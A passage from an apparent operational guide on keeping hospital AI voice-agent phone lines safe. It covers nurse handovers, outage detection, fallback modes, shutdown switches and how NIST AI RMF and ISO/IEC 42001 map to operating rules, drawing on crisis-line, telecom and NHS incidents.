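These inspections don't establish how many callers were harmed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2017) found that the line had missed its goal of answering 90% of calls within 30 seconds, but that very long waits were not common.

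From October 2017, the Veterans Crisis Line sent each call to the responder who had been free the longest at any of its sites. It also hired more people and forecast its staffing by the hour. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Veterans Crisis Line* (2019) reports that in the 2018 fiscal year, responders answered in 8 seconds on average and fewer than 3% of callers hung up. It gives a rollover rate of under 0.2% in one place and 1–2% in another, both far below the earlier 28%. Because the changes came close together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the improvement, though the queue formula predicts that pooling the sites would help.

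The backup failed again in 2022. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Contracted Backup Services for the Veterans Crisis Line* (2026) found that VA paid about $11.2 million over nearly a year for backup responders who took virtually no calls. A new subcontractor had started in July 2022 without the required security authorization or enough staff. Only two calls went to its center, both in August, and probably nobody answered either. VA officials knew by November that the center couldn't take calls, yet they kept approving the invoices and renewed the contract the following spring.

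By then VA had built its own basic backup system, so veterans may still have had cover. But the contract required the outside center to answer 10% of the calls that came through the contractor, and a weekly count would have exposed the problem within days. Hospitals that buy overflow cover from a nurse-line company should send it real calls every week and pay only for the service they receive.

Reaching a person does not guarantee help either. In testimony to Congress, the VA Office of Inspector General (2024) described a veteran who died by suicide on the evening of a text exchange with a crisis line responder. The responder had not properly assessed the risk or sought help from a family member who was there, and wrote an inaccurate summary of the exchange. The inspectors concluded that these failures contributed to the death. A service that logs only whether a human answered would record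 this contact as a success.

### Nights, weekends and promised callbacks

Small teams are inefficient, which makes night cover expensive. If the agent handed over four ten-minute calls an hour at night, one nurse would be busy two-thirds of the time, and callers would wait 20 minutes on average. A second nurse would cut the wait to about 75 seconds, but each nurse would then spend only a third of the night on calls. Several hospitals could share a night team to reduce the cost, if its nurses are licensed in all the states involved and can open each hospital's records.

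If a hospital can't afford this, it should limit what the agent does at night. It can turn off outbound check-ins after the day team leaves, so that the agent doesn't uncover symptoms when nobody can respond. But patients will still call in, and those who report a red flag need a way to get help overnight.

Callbacks can move less urgent work out of busy hours, but each one still takes a nurse's time. If the agent has promised 20 patients a call before four o'clock and two nurses are free from three, they can phone only 12 of them. The agent should offer only callback times that the rota has room for.

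A promised callback can easily end up with no one responsible for it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Medical Facilities’ Management of Specialty Care Calls* (2026) found that most leaders thought VA's standards for answering the phone applied only to its clinical call centers, so they did not effectively oversee calls to specialty clinics. FedManager's *Watchdog*, an article about the inspectors' findings on nearly a million untracked calls, describes a cancer patient's spouse who reached voicemail and never got the promised return calls.

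To prevent this, each callback should have a deadline, one named person responsible for it, and a second person who takes over if the first may miss the deadline. If the nurse hasn't reached the patient by half past three, the system alerts her supervisor, who still has time to call before four. When her shift ends, the nurse remains responsible until a colleague accepts the task. The task should stay open, even after a voicemail, until someone speaks with the patient or a clinician records a decision about what to do after failed attempts.

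### What the work does to the staff

How voice agents affect the people who take their transfers is still mostly conjecture. If an agent handles the easy calls, those that remain will probably be longer and more distressing. Nurses would also lose the brief refill calls that used to give them a rest between hard conversations. Longer calls lengthen queues. If the average call length rises from 10 to 12 minutes, the mean wait with ten nurses goes from 27 seconds to about two minutes.

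The crisis line offers some evidence about the support these staff need. As it hired responders for the new number, it went from about one supervisor for every 10 responders to one for every 20. Its leaders told the VA Office of Inspector General that more staff needed retraining and that supervisors had too little time to help. When the office surveyed frontline staff, 28% did not know or were unsure about the support available to them after a caller's suicide. The survey didn't measure burnout, so it can't show how the reduced supervision affected staff or callers.

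False alarms may be a bigger problem for nurses who work behind an agent. Only 24% of the transfers in the example are needed. A nurse who takes about 40 a day would get ten unneeded transfers in a row roughly every other day, and may have stopped expecting a serious problem by the time the eleventh caller mentions his chest. The doctors who received LOLA's alerts may have grown used to them too. Telling nurses why the agent transferred each call and what happened to the patient might keep them alert. The clinical lead could also use this information to decide which triggers to fix.

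Nurses may also lose skills they rarely use. The Veterans Crisis Line sent its backup center 1,200 calls a month that its own staff could have answered, solely to keep the backup center's responders in practice. The inspectors describe the arrangement but don't report whether it worked.

A hospital could do something similar by sending each nurse five routine calls per shift. At four minutes a call, a team of ten would spend a total of about a third of one person's day on these calls. The nurses would stay familiar with the tasks they must take over if the agent fails, and get some relief from the hard calls. The agent's containment rate would fall slightly, so the hospital should exclude these calls from any target it sets for the vendor.

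## Keeping the phone line working when the technology fails

On the line with 10,000 calls a day, ten nurses can take the 392 calls that a working agent hands over. If the agent stops, the other 9,600 callers also need another way to get help. The hospital has to decide beforehand who will wait, notice the failure quickly and move callers to a simpler service. The best accounts of such failures come from emergency phone lines, the NHS, AI companies and one clinical trial that lost its vendor. The time limits and thresholds below are illustrative, and a hospital would have to adjust them for its own line.

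Disruptions to AI services seem to be getting more common. Ookla, which collects outage reports from the public, counted the days when US reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's daily median. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). These figures measure complaints rather than downtime. Each median covers the whole period, so a service that gained many users would cross the threshold more easily in 2026.

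### What the patient hears

Users usually can't tell which part of an AI service has broken. As Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) explains, a stalled request may look like an outage of the whole platform when the fault lies in the login service or the network. The table gives the typical signs for a voice agent.

| What fails | What the patient hears | How the hospital can detect it | What takes over |
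|---|---|---|---|
| Telephony | A busy tone, silence or a dropped call | Test calls from outside; fewer calls than usual for that hour | A second phone carrier |
| Speech recognition | Repeated requests to say it again, or replies to something the patient didn't say | A rise in failed turns across all calls | A second recognizer, or keypad questions |
| Language model | Long pauses or odd answers | Response times; test conversations with known correct outcomes | A model from another company, then a fixed menu |
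| Speech output | Silence or garbled words | Checks on the sound that reaches the phone line | Stored recordings |
| Patient-record tools | An apology, or confirmation of a booking that doesn't exist | The agent looks up each booking after making it | Staff with a recent copy of the essential records |
| The vendor | Any of these, or nothing at all | Test calls that don't use the vendor's systems | The hospital's own menu and staff |

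Many systems rely on health checks, which are automatic requests that test whether a service responds. These checks can pass even when patients are getting no help. For example, if the speech synthesizer outputs silence, the model still writes sensible replies and the transcript looks normal, so the problem shows up only in the audio on the phone line.

Slow replies are also easy to miss. If a model answers 90% of turns in one second and the other 10% in 12 seconds, the average is 2.1 seconds, which may not trigger an alarm. But if the slow turns occur at random, 88% of patients will hear at least one 12-second silence in a 20-turn call. Some will hang up, and others will start talking just as the reply arrives. The hospital should therefore track the slowest replies as well as the average. *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), an article by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that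 ordinary monitoring often misses declines in a language model's performance and recommends watching for unusual responses too.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

On September 18, 2025, about 75% of emergency calls from Optus phones in parts of Australia failed for almost 14 hours, while ordinary calls went through. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's commentary, summarizes the independent review by Kerry Schott. Optus's contractor, Nokia, was upgrading 18 firewalls, which control the traffic in a network. After 15 successful upgrades, an engineer with doubts about the procedure took the next firewall out of service as a precaution, but nobody diverted its traffic. Ordinary calls switched to another route automatically, but emergency calls did not.

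Both companies received alerts. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had caused a false alarm, and Optus's engineers asked Nokia about the alerts but investigated no further. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure. Telstra, which runs the emergency call platform, saw nothing unusual. It told an inquiry that 66 of the 605 affected phone numbers had reached another network, too few over 14 hours to stand out, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Five callers reported the problem to Optus's call center, which didn't pass on their warnings, according to Ground News' digest of press coverage, *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*.

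More than 450 emergency calls failed, and Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports that the failures were linked to two deaths. The regulator took Optus to court in July 2026 over 1,005 alleged breaches of the emergency-call rules.

The Schott Review blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers correctly followed the procedure they had been given, which three reviewers had checked. If so, stricter discipline would not have helped, because the procedure itself was wrong. Test calls would have helped in either case. With 75% of emergency calls failing at random, three test calls from the affected area would have had a 98% chance of including at least one failure.

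A hospital can miss a failure in transfers to nurses if its parking and appointment calls still work. It should monitor each route, language and clinic separately. When an alert appears during an upgrade, staff should treat it as real until a test call reaches a person.

### Timers, test calls and shut-off switches

The table shows possible settings for the main controls. They are starting points for testing, with no trial behind them.

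| Control | Illustrative setting | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Silence from the agent | 3 seconds after the patient stops speaking | Play a stored "One moment, please" |
| Continued silence from the agent | 8 seconds | Move the call to the fallback service |
| Silence from the patient | 10 seconds, then 20 | Ask if they are there, then bring in a staff member |
| Failed turns in one call | 2 | Offer a person |
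| Failed turns across all calls | 10% over five minutes, when 3% is normal | Alert the engineers and try the second recognizer |
| Test calls | Every five minutes on each route | Repeat a failed test at once, then switch routes if it fails again |
| Circuit breaker | 10 of the last 50 requests fail or take over 4 seconds | Stop using that service for 60 seconds |
| Staff switch | Works within two minutes | Send all calls to the hospital's own menu |

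The timer for the agent's silence has to run in the phone system, because a crashed agent can't time its own silence. Two failed turns in one call may only mean that the patient has a bad line, but a rise in failed turns across hundreds of calls points to a broken component.

A test call should follow the same path as a patient's call. The hospital can have a computer phone the public number from an outside network, play a recorded "I have chest pain" and check that the agent gives the emergency advice. A separate script should test the transfer to a nurse, using a line reserved for tests so that they don't take up nurses' time. If the tests run every five minutes and the hospital gets 1,000 calls an hour, about 83 people could call between tests, so the timers on live calls are still necessary. A test with a clear recording may also pass when the speech recognizer is misunderstanding patients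 with strong accents.

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a failing service. Normally, the breaker lets every request through and counts failures. When the count reaches the limit, it sends all requests straight to the backup. After a pause, it sends one test request to the original service. If that fails, the pause starts again. If it succeeds, the breaker lets through a few more requests before it returns to normal. Without a breaker, every patient would wait out the eight-second timer before moving to the backup.

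A limit of three failures in 50 requests would make the breaker far too sensitive. If 2% of requests fail at random on a normal day, about 8% of batches of 50 would reach that limit. The chance of a batch reaching a limit of 10 is about one in 20 million.

Fixing one failure can worsen another, as happened at Optus. After some phones had trouble retrying failed emergency calls, the company shortened its timer for emergency call connection attempts from 600 seconds to 10. The Schott Review found that the shorter timer appeared to be the only significant difference between how emergency calls behaved on Optus and on other Australian networks. Optus has since restored the 600-second setting. A hospital should repeat all its failure tests after changing any timer.

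Automatic controls can't catch every failure. If an agent gives fluent but wrong advice about a medicine, its response times and error counts may still look normal. A nurse or shift supervisor who hears about the problem should be able to turn the agent off at once. The simplest method is a setting at the hospital's phone carrier that redirects the public number. Staff should be able to use it without the vendor's login or permission, and they should practice on a quiet morning each month. Nobody who uses it in good faith should be blamed for a false alarm.

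### Why some backups fail together

Suppose an agent and its backup are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both will be down for only about 13 minutes a year. But if they share a phone carrier that is down 0.1% of the time, patients will lose both for almost nine hours a year from that cause alone. The carrier Optus had another outage on September 11, 2026, which affected voice calls in several parts of Australia for 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*.

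Shared models are a similar risk. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for every customer. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

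Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also had to be restored. A hospital set up to reach Fable 5 through all three would still have had no working model. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic's other models kept working that day, so an older Claude model would have been an adequate backup. It might not have been adequate ten days earlier, on June 2, when an outage caused errors in several Anthropic products, including the API that other companies' software uses. The backup model should therefore come from a different company and run on a different cloud.

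The hospital may not know which model its vendor uses. After Fable 5 was suspended, the research firm Forrester advised companies to list the AI models in the products they buy and ask each supplier whether it has tested a backup plan. *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない* (石川, 2026) reports that Forrester also warned that the law might forbid a supplier to give notice of a suspension. According to the same article, few businesses were likely to have felt an immediate effect, because Fable 5 had been available for only about three days. The suspension shows that a model can disappear suddenly, but it isn't evidence of how well a hospital would cope without one it had used for a year.

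### NHS 111 without its software

In August 2022, a ransomware attack on the software company Advanced disrupted NHS 111. The attackers got in through a customer account that didn't require a second proof of identity at login, according to *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025), a statement from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. One customer's weak login can therefore put a supplier's other customers at risk.

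When a cyberattack hit an NHS 111 supplier, call handlers lost the system they used to dispatch ambulances, book urgent appointments and arrange emergency prescriptions. *NHS 111 service vendor hit by cyberattack that sounds like ransomware incident* (Dissent, 2022) reposted a news report that staff were "working on paper". The supplier claimed on its website that 85% of NHS 111 services used the software. Urgent care doctors had to share patient records in Word documents, according to *Failure to guard against data hack could see £6m fine* (Colivicchi, 2024).

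A voice agent that loses access to patient records can hand its calls to nurses, but they may have lost access too. The hospital should keep a recent copy of the essential information somewhere that doesn't depend on the main record system. For post-discharge calls, that could be an encrypted list, updated every hour, of each patient's phone number, diagnosis, medicines and responsible nurse. Staff also need paper forms and someone to enter them once the system returns. Otherwise the record will be missing the advice that patients received during the outage.

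### From a second model to a recorded message

If the language model fails, the service can move down through four degraded modes.

| Order | Degraded mode | What it needs | What patients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second language model | Phones, speech components and another company's model | Some accuracy, until the hospital has tested it fully |
| 2 | Fixed menu | Phones and stored recordings | The chance to explain the problem in their own words |
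| 3 | Human queue | Phones and enough staff | A quick answer |
| 4 | Recorded message with emergency advice | A phone carrier | Any contact with a person |

The second model needs its own tests and handover threshold. Thoughtworks says switching between several models is worth considering but potentially problematic. A hospital can reduce the risk by restricting the second model to simple tasks such as bookings, while fixed rules still check for red flags and staff handle everything else.

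The fixed menu should open with emergency advice and then ask callers to press 1 for a new or worsening symptom. Patients in the chemotherapy trials used keypads every day, but they had enrolled in a study and knew what to expect. A frightened first-time caller may press nothing. The system should send that caller to a person, since repeating the menu won't help someone who can't operate the phone.

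The recorded message is the last fallback because it leaves the patient to act alone. It should tell anyone with a dangerous symptom to hang up and dial 911, give the 988 crisis line for suicidal thoughts, and say when to try again. The phone carrier should host the recording, because if it plays from the vendor's server, it will fail when the agent does.

The service won't always move through the modes in this order. A second model can't help when the phone line is down, so the carrier should go straight to another route or the message. Calls in progress also need special treatment. If the model crashes just after a patient has mentioned chest pressure, she should hear the emergency advice immediately and go to the front of the nurse queue instead of starting again at the menu. The phone system can do this only if it stores her latest risk rating outside the agent.

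### When 1,000 calls an hour lose the agent

The line with 10,000 calls over ten hours receives 1,000 an hour. If a person had to spend ten minutes on each, the hourly work would come to 10,000 minutes:

1,000 calls × 10 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = about 167 staff busy at once

Even 167 people would fall behind. That number leaves no time for breaks, and Erlang C predicts that spare staff are needed when calls arrive in bursts. The ten nurses can take 60 calls an hour, so 940 people would be waiting after the first hour. Answering them would take the nurses nearly 16 more hours, even if no one else called.

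Long queues also tie up phone lines. If callers wait 20 minutes each, the hospital needs about 333 lines to hold them all. If it has only 200, the other callers would get a busy tone, including some with chest pain. The emergency advice therefore has to play as soon as the call connects, and callers who can safely try another day need to be told so quickly.

A menu can sort the calls into groups that a smaller staff can handle. The table shows one possible division.

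| Reason for calling | Calls an hour | What happens during the outage | Staff busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or worsening symptom | 100 | A nurse spends three minutes deciding how urgent it is; 20 callers then get a full ten-minute call | About 8 nurses |
| Medicine about to run out | 150 | A clerk takes a four-minute call and passes clinical questions to a pharmacist | 10 clerks |
| Appointment today or tomorrow | 150 | A clerk takes a four-minute call | 10 clerks |
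| Everything else | 600 | A message directs callers to the website or asks them to call another day | None |

The ten nurses can now keep up if the hospital can borrow more than 20 clerks from other work. The service has turned away the 60% of callers who had questions about parking or bills. It should not offer them all a callback from staff, because 600 callbacks of four minutes each would add 40 hours of work for every hour of the outage. The agent can phone them once it has recovered and passed its tests.

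The plan fails if too many callers press 1. If 300 press it because it is the quickest way to reach a person, three-minute first conversations alone will keep 15 nurses busy for an hour. Some patients will also press the wrong key. For example, a woman who is too weak to travel may ring only to move her appointment. Clerks therefore need to ask every caller about new symptoms and have a direct line to a nurse.

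The hospital can also delay its outbound check-ins. A routine reminder can wait a week, but a heart failure patient discharged two days ago should go on a list for a nurse to phone the same day, because the patient may be waiting for that call to mention trouble breathing.

### A trial that lost its vendor

A voice agent can become unavailable even when its technology works. CHAT-AF, an Australian trial of AI calls to people with atrial fibrillation, stopped early after another organization acquired its technology supplier. Trivedi and colleagues had planned to recruit 385 patients at several hospitals, but had enrolled 103 at one hospital when recruitment ended in July 2021. They assigned 82 to seven automated calls over six months, along with an educational website, and 21 to usual care.

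The supplier had warned the researchers and gave them reports on how far each patient had got. Twenty of the 82 had already received all seven calls. For the other 62, the researchers put the same questions and advice into online surveys and sent the links by text message or email. They also looked for another supplier but couldn't find one that met their specifications. With little money left, they ended the study.

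Patients completed 66.9% of the 338 automated calls and 52.8% of the 212 surveys. The researchers suggest that patients may have preferred the calls because they felt more like a human conversation. But most of the surveys came towards the end of the program, when patients may have been losing interest, so we can't conclude from this comparison that calls work better. The surveys still have a weakness as a fallback, because patients left nearly half of them incomplete, and staff can't learn about a worsening symptom from a survey the patient never opened.

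After six months, quality of life was 2.08 points higher with the program than with usual care, on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.79 points worse to 11.96 points better. The trial as planned could have detected a difference of 7 points, but the shortened trial couldn't confirm or rule out a benefit of that size. Scores rose from 69.9 to 79.9 in the program group and from 70.3 to 74.9 in the usual-care group, where only 18 people completed the final questionnaire.

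The researchers were fortunate to have notice and a record of each patient's progress. A hospital should secure both in its contract, along with ownership of the phone number and the call scripts. It should also get the technical details it needs while the supplier is still cooperating. Trivedi and colleagues couldn't get information about their system's speech recognition because the software was proprietary and the company had changed hands.

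### Finding the patients whose calls failed

Restoring the service doesn't help a patient who called during the outage and gave up. Australian phone companies must arrange welfare checks when emergency calls fail in a major outage, as the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Department's supplementary submission to the Triple Zero service outage Senate inquiry* (2026) explains. After a Telstra outage in July 2026 blocked more than 600 emergency calls, the company carried out 639 checks and found seven callers who needed help, according to The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week*.

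After a failure, a hospital can use its phone carrier's records to identify the patients affected, since the agent's own log may have a gap. Nurses should first call patients who mentioned a symptom before the call failed, then those who hung up while waiting for a nurse. The hospital should also check on recently discharged patients who missed a call from the agent. People who called about parking can be sent a text message later.

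Some services may recover later than others. Telstra had restored most services by 4 p.m. on the first day, but emergency calls had problems until 1:30 p.m. the next day. A hospital should reopen each route only after test calls on that route succeed. It could return 10% of new calls to the agent, watch the timers and error counts for half an hour, and then add the rest in stages. The extra clerks and nurses should stay until the last stage is complete, in case the agent fails again.

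## Turning NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 into operating rules

A hospital can write good rules for handing patients over and find a year later that nobody follows them, perhaps because the nurse who planned the rota has left or the vendor has replaced the model. Hospitals can use two general documents on managing AI to keep their rules in force: the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard.

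Neither document deals specifically with patients or phone calls, so the operating rules below are interpretations of broad wording. The evidence for them is mainly the documents' text, which shows what an organization should do but not whether doing it keeps patients safe.

### A voluntary framework and a certifiable standard

NIST released the AI RMF for voluntary use in January 2023, according to its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework's four functions are govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the setting and what could go wrong in it), measure (testing and monitoring), and manage (what the organization does about the risks it has found).

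Each function contains numbered outcomes, such as MANAGE 2.4, which concerns the ability to turn an AI system off. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) cautions that the outcomes are not a checklist. A companion Playbook suggests ways to achieve them, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Because the framework has no pass mark, a vendor's claim to be "aligned with NIST" is hard to check. A buyer should ask which outcomes the vendor has addressed and request a record for each.

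ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organization uses to direct its work with AI. It applies to organizations of any size that provide or use AI, so a hospital and its vendor can both adopt it. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, including leadership, risk assessment, internal audit and corrective action. Annex A lists controls, and Annex B gives implementation guidance under matching numbers, so B.9.4 explains how to implement control A.9.4.

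*ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide from the consultancy RiskProfs, lists 38 controls in nine groups. An organization chooses the controls that apply to its risks and justifies omitting the rest in a Statement of Applicability. An independent certification body can then audit and certify the organization.

The organization also decides which part of itself the management system covers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an unchanged national edition of ISO/IEC 42001, defines "organization" so that it can mean only the part of a larger body within the system's scope. A vendor's certificate might therefore cover how its engineers build the agent but not the contractor that answers its overflow calls, and it can't cover the hospital's own nurses. A hospital should read the certificate's scope and the Statement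 of Applicability before relying on either.

### Current versions and revisions

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, but NIST is revising it. A search through late November 2026 found no new release. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

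This revision could unintentionally affect handovers. GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on who oversees an AI system, is in a category whose title refers to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST may keep the outcome but move or renumber it, so a hospital should copy the wording of each outcome into its own rules rather than cite only the number.

NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to one technology or setting. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. Healthcare counts as critical infrastructure in the United States, so the second profile may eventually give hospitals more specific advice.

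A change of name may confuse readers looking for this work on NIST's website. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, now uses that term for AI in general, though the framework keeps its old title. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, uses "SI" in the same way. The bulletin announces a report on incidents that include malfunctions and unintended actions, and lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a matter for future work to clarify.

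ISO and IEC published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The European standards body CEN approved it as a European Standard on March 13, 2026, without changing the text. According to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), national standards bodies had to adopt it by September 2026. Adoption gives it the status of a national standard, but it doesn't oblige a hospital to follow it, and a certificate doesn't by itself prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

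### The passages that bear on a handover

Under the framework's GOVERN 3.2 outcome, the organization defines people's different roles in working with and overseeing an AI system. Under MAP 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" would not satisfy either outcome. UC San Diego Health, which uses that label for its endoscopy calls, would have to specify who reviews the results of the calls, how soon, and what that person can do about a wrong instruction.

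Under MEASURE 2.6, the organization has to demonstrate that the system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits. Its safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures. For a voice agent, failing safely means that a patient who gets silence or an unanswerable question soon reaches a person or a working menu.

Under MANAGE 2.4, the organization needs a way to bypass or shut down a system that doesn't perform as intended, and people who know that doing so is their job. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook, suggests deciding in advance which incidents should trigger a bypass, reviewing the backup plans regularly and preserving evidence. After each shutdown, the organization should look for the root cause, and the system should meet set criteria before it returns to service.

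Three more outcomes cover events that are harder to plan for. GOVERN 6.2 requires contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems from other companies. MANAGE 2.3 covers the response to previously unidentified risks. MANAGE 4.1 calls for a post-launch monitoring plan that includes user feedback, ways to override the system, incident response and change management. The Playbook also lists warning signs in a supplier, such as irregular software releases, sparse documentation and poor change management, which a hospital might notice months before an outage.

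The ISO/IEC 42001 controls overlap with much of this. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) includes operation and monitoring, event logs, communication of incidents and responsible use. Other controls cover roles, suppliers and the system's effects on individuals. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* notes that the controls on resources extend to people and their competence. For handoffs, those people include the nurses who take the calls.

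The control on event logs leaves much for the hospital to decide. As worded in Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*, it lets the organization determine when to keep logs but requires them at least while the system is in use. A log of only when each call began and ended might meet that requirement, but it couldn't show whether a nurse ever spoke to the patient. The hospital also needs to record when the agent decided to hand over, whom it called, who accepted, when the conversation began and what the nurse decided.

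### Limits of the crosswalk

NIST hosts a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of the AI RMF to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital can use it to avoid keeping two sets of records. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits the table to Microsoft. The table uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 rather than the published edition, and it contains minor errors, such as labeling the guidance on roles "Management review inputs" in one entry.

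Some of its matches are weak where they matter most for handovers. For MANAGE 2.4, on turning a system off, it lists guidance on intended use, documentation and responsible development, but not on operation and monitoring. A hospital that follows only these links could document the agent fully without ever testing its shutdown.

For GOVERN 6.2, on contingency plans, the crosswalk lists only guidance on allocating responsibilities and managing suppliers. Making the vendor contractually responsible for outages doesn't ensure that patients' calls are answered during one. For MANAGE 4.3, on telling people about incidents, the crosswalk omits the ISO guidance called "Communication of incidents", though it cites that guidance elsewhere.

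NIST also hosts a crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, a separate document about assessing an AI system's impact. The crosswalk matches the framework's accountability category to that document's sections on allocating responsibilities and on approval. The impact assessment for a voice agent needs someone with the authority to reject the deployment.

### From duties to rules

The table turns ten duties into rules for a clinical phone line. The times are illustrative, either taken from earlier sections or suggested here, and each hospital would have to set its own. Most pairings of AI RMF outcomes with ISO controls follow the crosswalk, except those for human oversight and incident communication, where other controls fit better.

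| Duty | Operating rule | Owner | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define who oversees the agent (GOVERN 3.2; A.3.2) | Every shift has one named nurse in charge of handovers and a named deputy | Chief nurse | The rota for a week the auditor picks, compared with the phone system's logins |
| Define and assess human oversight (MAP 3.5; A.9.2) | Each trigger has a written definition and a time limit, and the vendor can't change either alone | Clinical lead | The signed list with its history, and two clinicians' separate readings of the same calls |
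| Assess the harm to patients (MAP 5.1; A.5.2) | The hospital assesses each type of call separately, including calls from patients whom speech recognition serves badly | Clinical safety lead | A dated assessment that names the person who accepted each remaining risk |
| Fail safely (MEASURE 2.6; A.6.2.6) | After 8 seconds of silence from the agent, the phone system moves the patient to the fallback service | Telephony manager | Recordings of test calls in which staff stopped the agent on purpose |
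| Turn the agent off (MANAGE 2.4; A.9.4) | A named person on each shift can reroute all calls within two minutes, without the vendor's help | Shift supervisor | Monthly drill records and the phone carrier's log for the same minutes |
| Prepare for a supplier's failure (GOVERN 6.2; A.10.2 and A.10.3) | The overflow center takes real calls every week, and the backup model comes from a different company | Contract manager | Weekly counts of answered calls, set against the invoices |
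| Respond to a new kind of risk (MANAGE 2.3; clause 10.2) | Any staff member can report a concern, and the clinical lead decides the same day whether to restrict the agent | Clinical lead | Reports with the time of each decision, including decisions to do nothing |
| Control changes after launch (MANAGE 4.1; A.6.2.6) | Nobody puts a new model, instruction or timer into use until the handover tests pass | Operations manager | The hospital's change log, compared with the vendor's release notes |
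| Keep event logs (MEASURE 2.4; A.6.2.8) | The system records every step from the decision to hand over to the nurse's outcome | IT lead | A full timeline for any call the auditor names |
| Tell people about incidents (MANAGE 4.3; A.8.4) | Staff phone patients whose symptom calls failed the same day and inform the vendor | Patient safety officer | A list of affected patients, with the time and result of each contact |

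The named owner of a rule needs the authority to act on it. If the shift supervisor has to ask a director before turning off the agent, the director is the real owner and must be reachable at any hour. Nobody whose pay depends on containment should own the rule for clinical triggers. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so an executive should approve the overall limits that the clinical lead proposes.

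A policy stating that "staff can deactivate the system at any time" is weak evidence that they can. A drill record is much stronger because it can show who used the switch, when they decided to use it, when the first test call reached the menu and what went wrong. The carrier's log is stronger still, because the person running the drill can't edit it.

### How a duty becomes a number of minutes

MANAGE 2.4 contains no time limit, so the hospital has to set one by estimating how many patients a faulty agent would affect while it keeps running. The example line receives 1,000 calls an hour, or about 17 a minute, and 1% of callers need a human.

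Suppose the agent starts giving unsafe advice just after a successful test call. The next test detects the problem five minutes later, the supervisor takes three minutes to decide, and the switch takes two. In those ten minutes, about 167 patients call, and between one and two of them need a human.

Now suppose that only the vendor can turn the agent off and takes 45 minutes to do it. The total rises to 53 minutes, during which about 880 patients call and nearly nine of them need a human. Both hospitals have a way to deactivate the agent and a person responsible for it, but the second hospital exposes about five times as many patients to the fault.

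By this calculation, cutting the switch from two minutes to one would spare 17 callers from reaching the faulty agent, and running the tests every two minutes instead of every five would spare up to 50. But test calls can miss a subtle fault for days, and for such faults a quick way for nurses to report problems would help more than a faster switch.

The hospital also has to decide when a repaired agent may return to service. The Playbook recommends setting criteria for this but doesn't supply them. A reasonable set would require a successful test on every route, a signature from the clinical lead and an explanation of the fault, since an unexplained fault may recur.

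### The numbers neither document contains

Neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a nurse response time, a minimum sensitivity for detecting urgent calls, a transfer type or a staffing level. NIST describes its framework as independent of sector and use, and ISO/IEC 42001 avoids specific guidance on management processes, according to its introduction. Both documents also have to cover systems such as bank chatbots and factory cameras, so a time limit for answering patients would not belong in them.

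Two hospitals could therefore satisfy the same wording with very different phone lines. At one, a nurse joins an urgent call within a minute. At the other, the agent sends a message to a shared inbox, and a clerk reads it within two working days. Both can name an owner, follow their written process and keep good records.

The second hospital would still have a problem under ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard requires it to assess and treat its risks. An auditor could ask how it concluded that a caller with chest pain can wait two days. But the hospital could use a weak risk assessment to justify a weak rule, and an auditor without clinical training may not notice the weakness in either.

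The missing numbers have to come from a clinical risk assessment. Clinicians list what could go wrong and estimate how often it would happen and how badly it would hurt patients. They then decide how much of that risk they can accept, which determines the other numbers.

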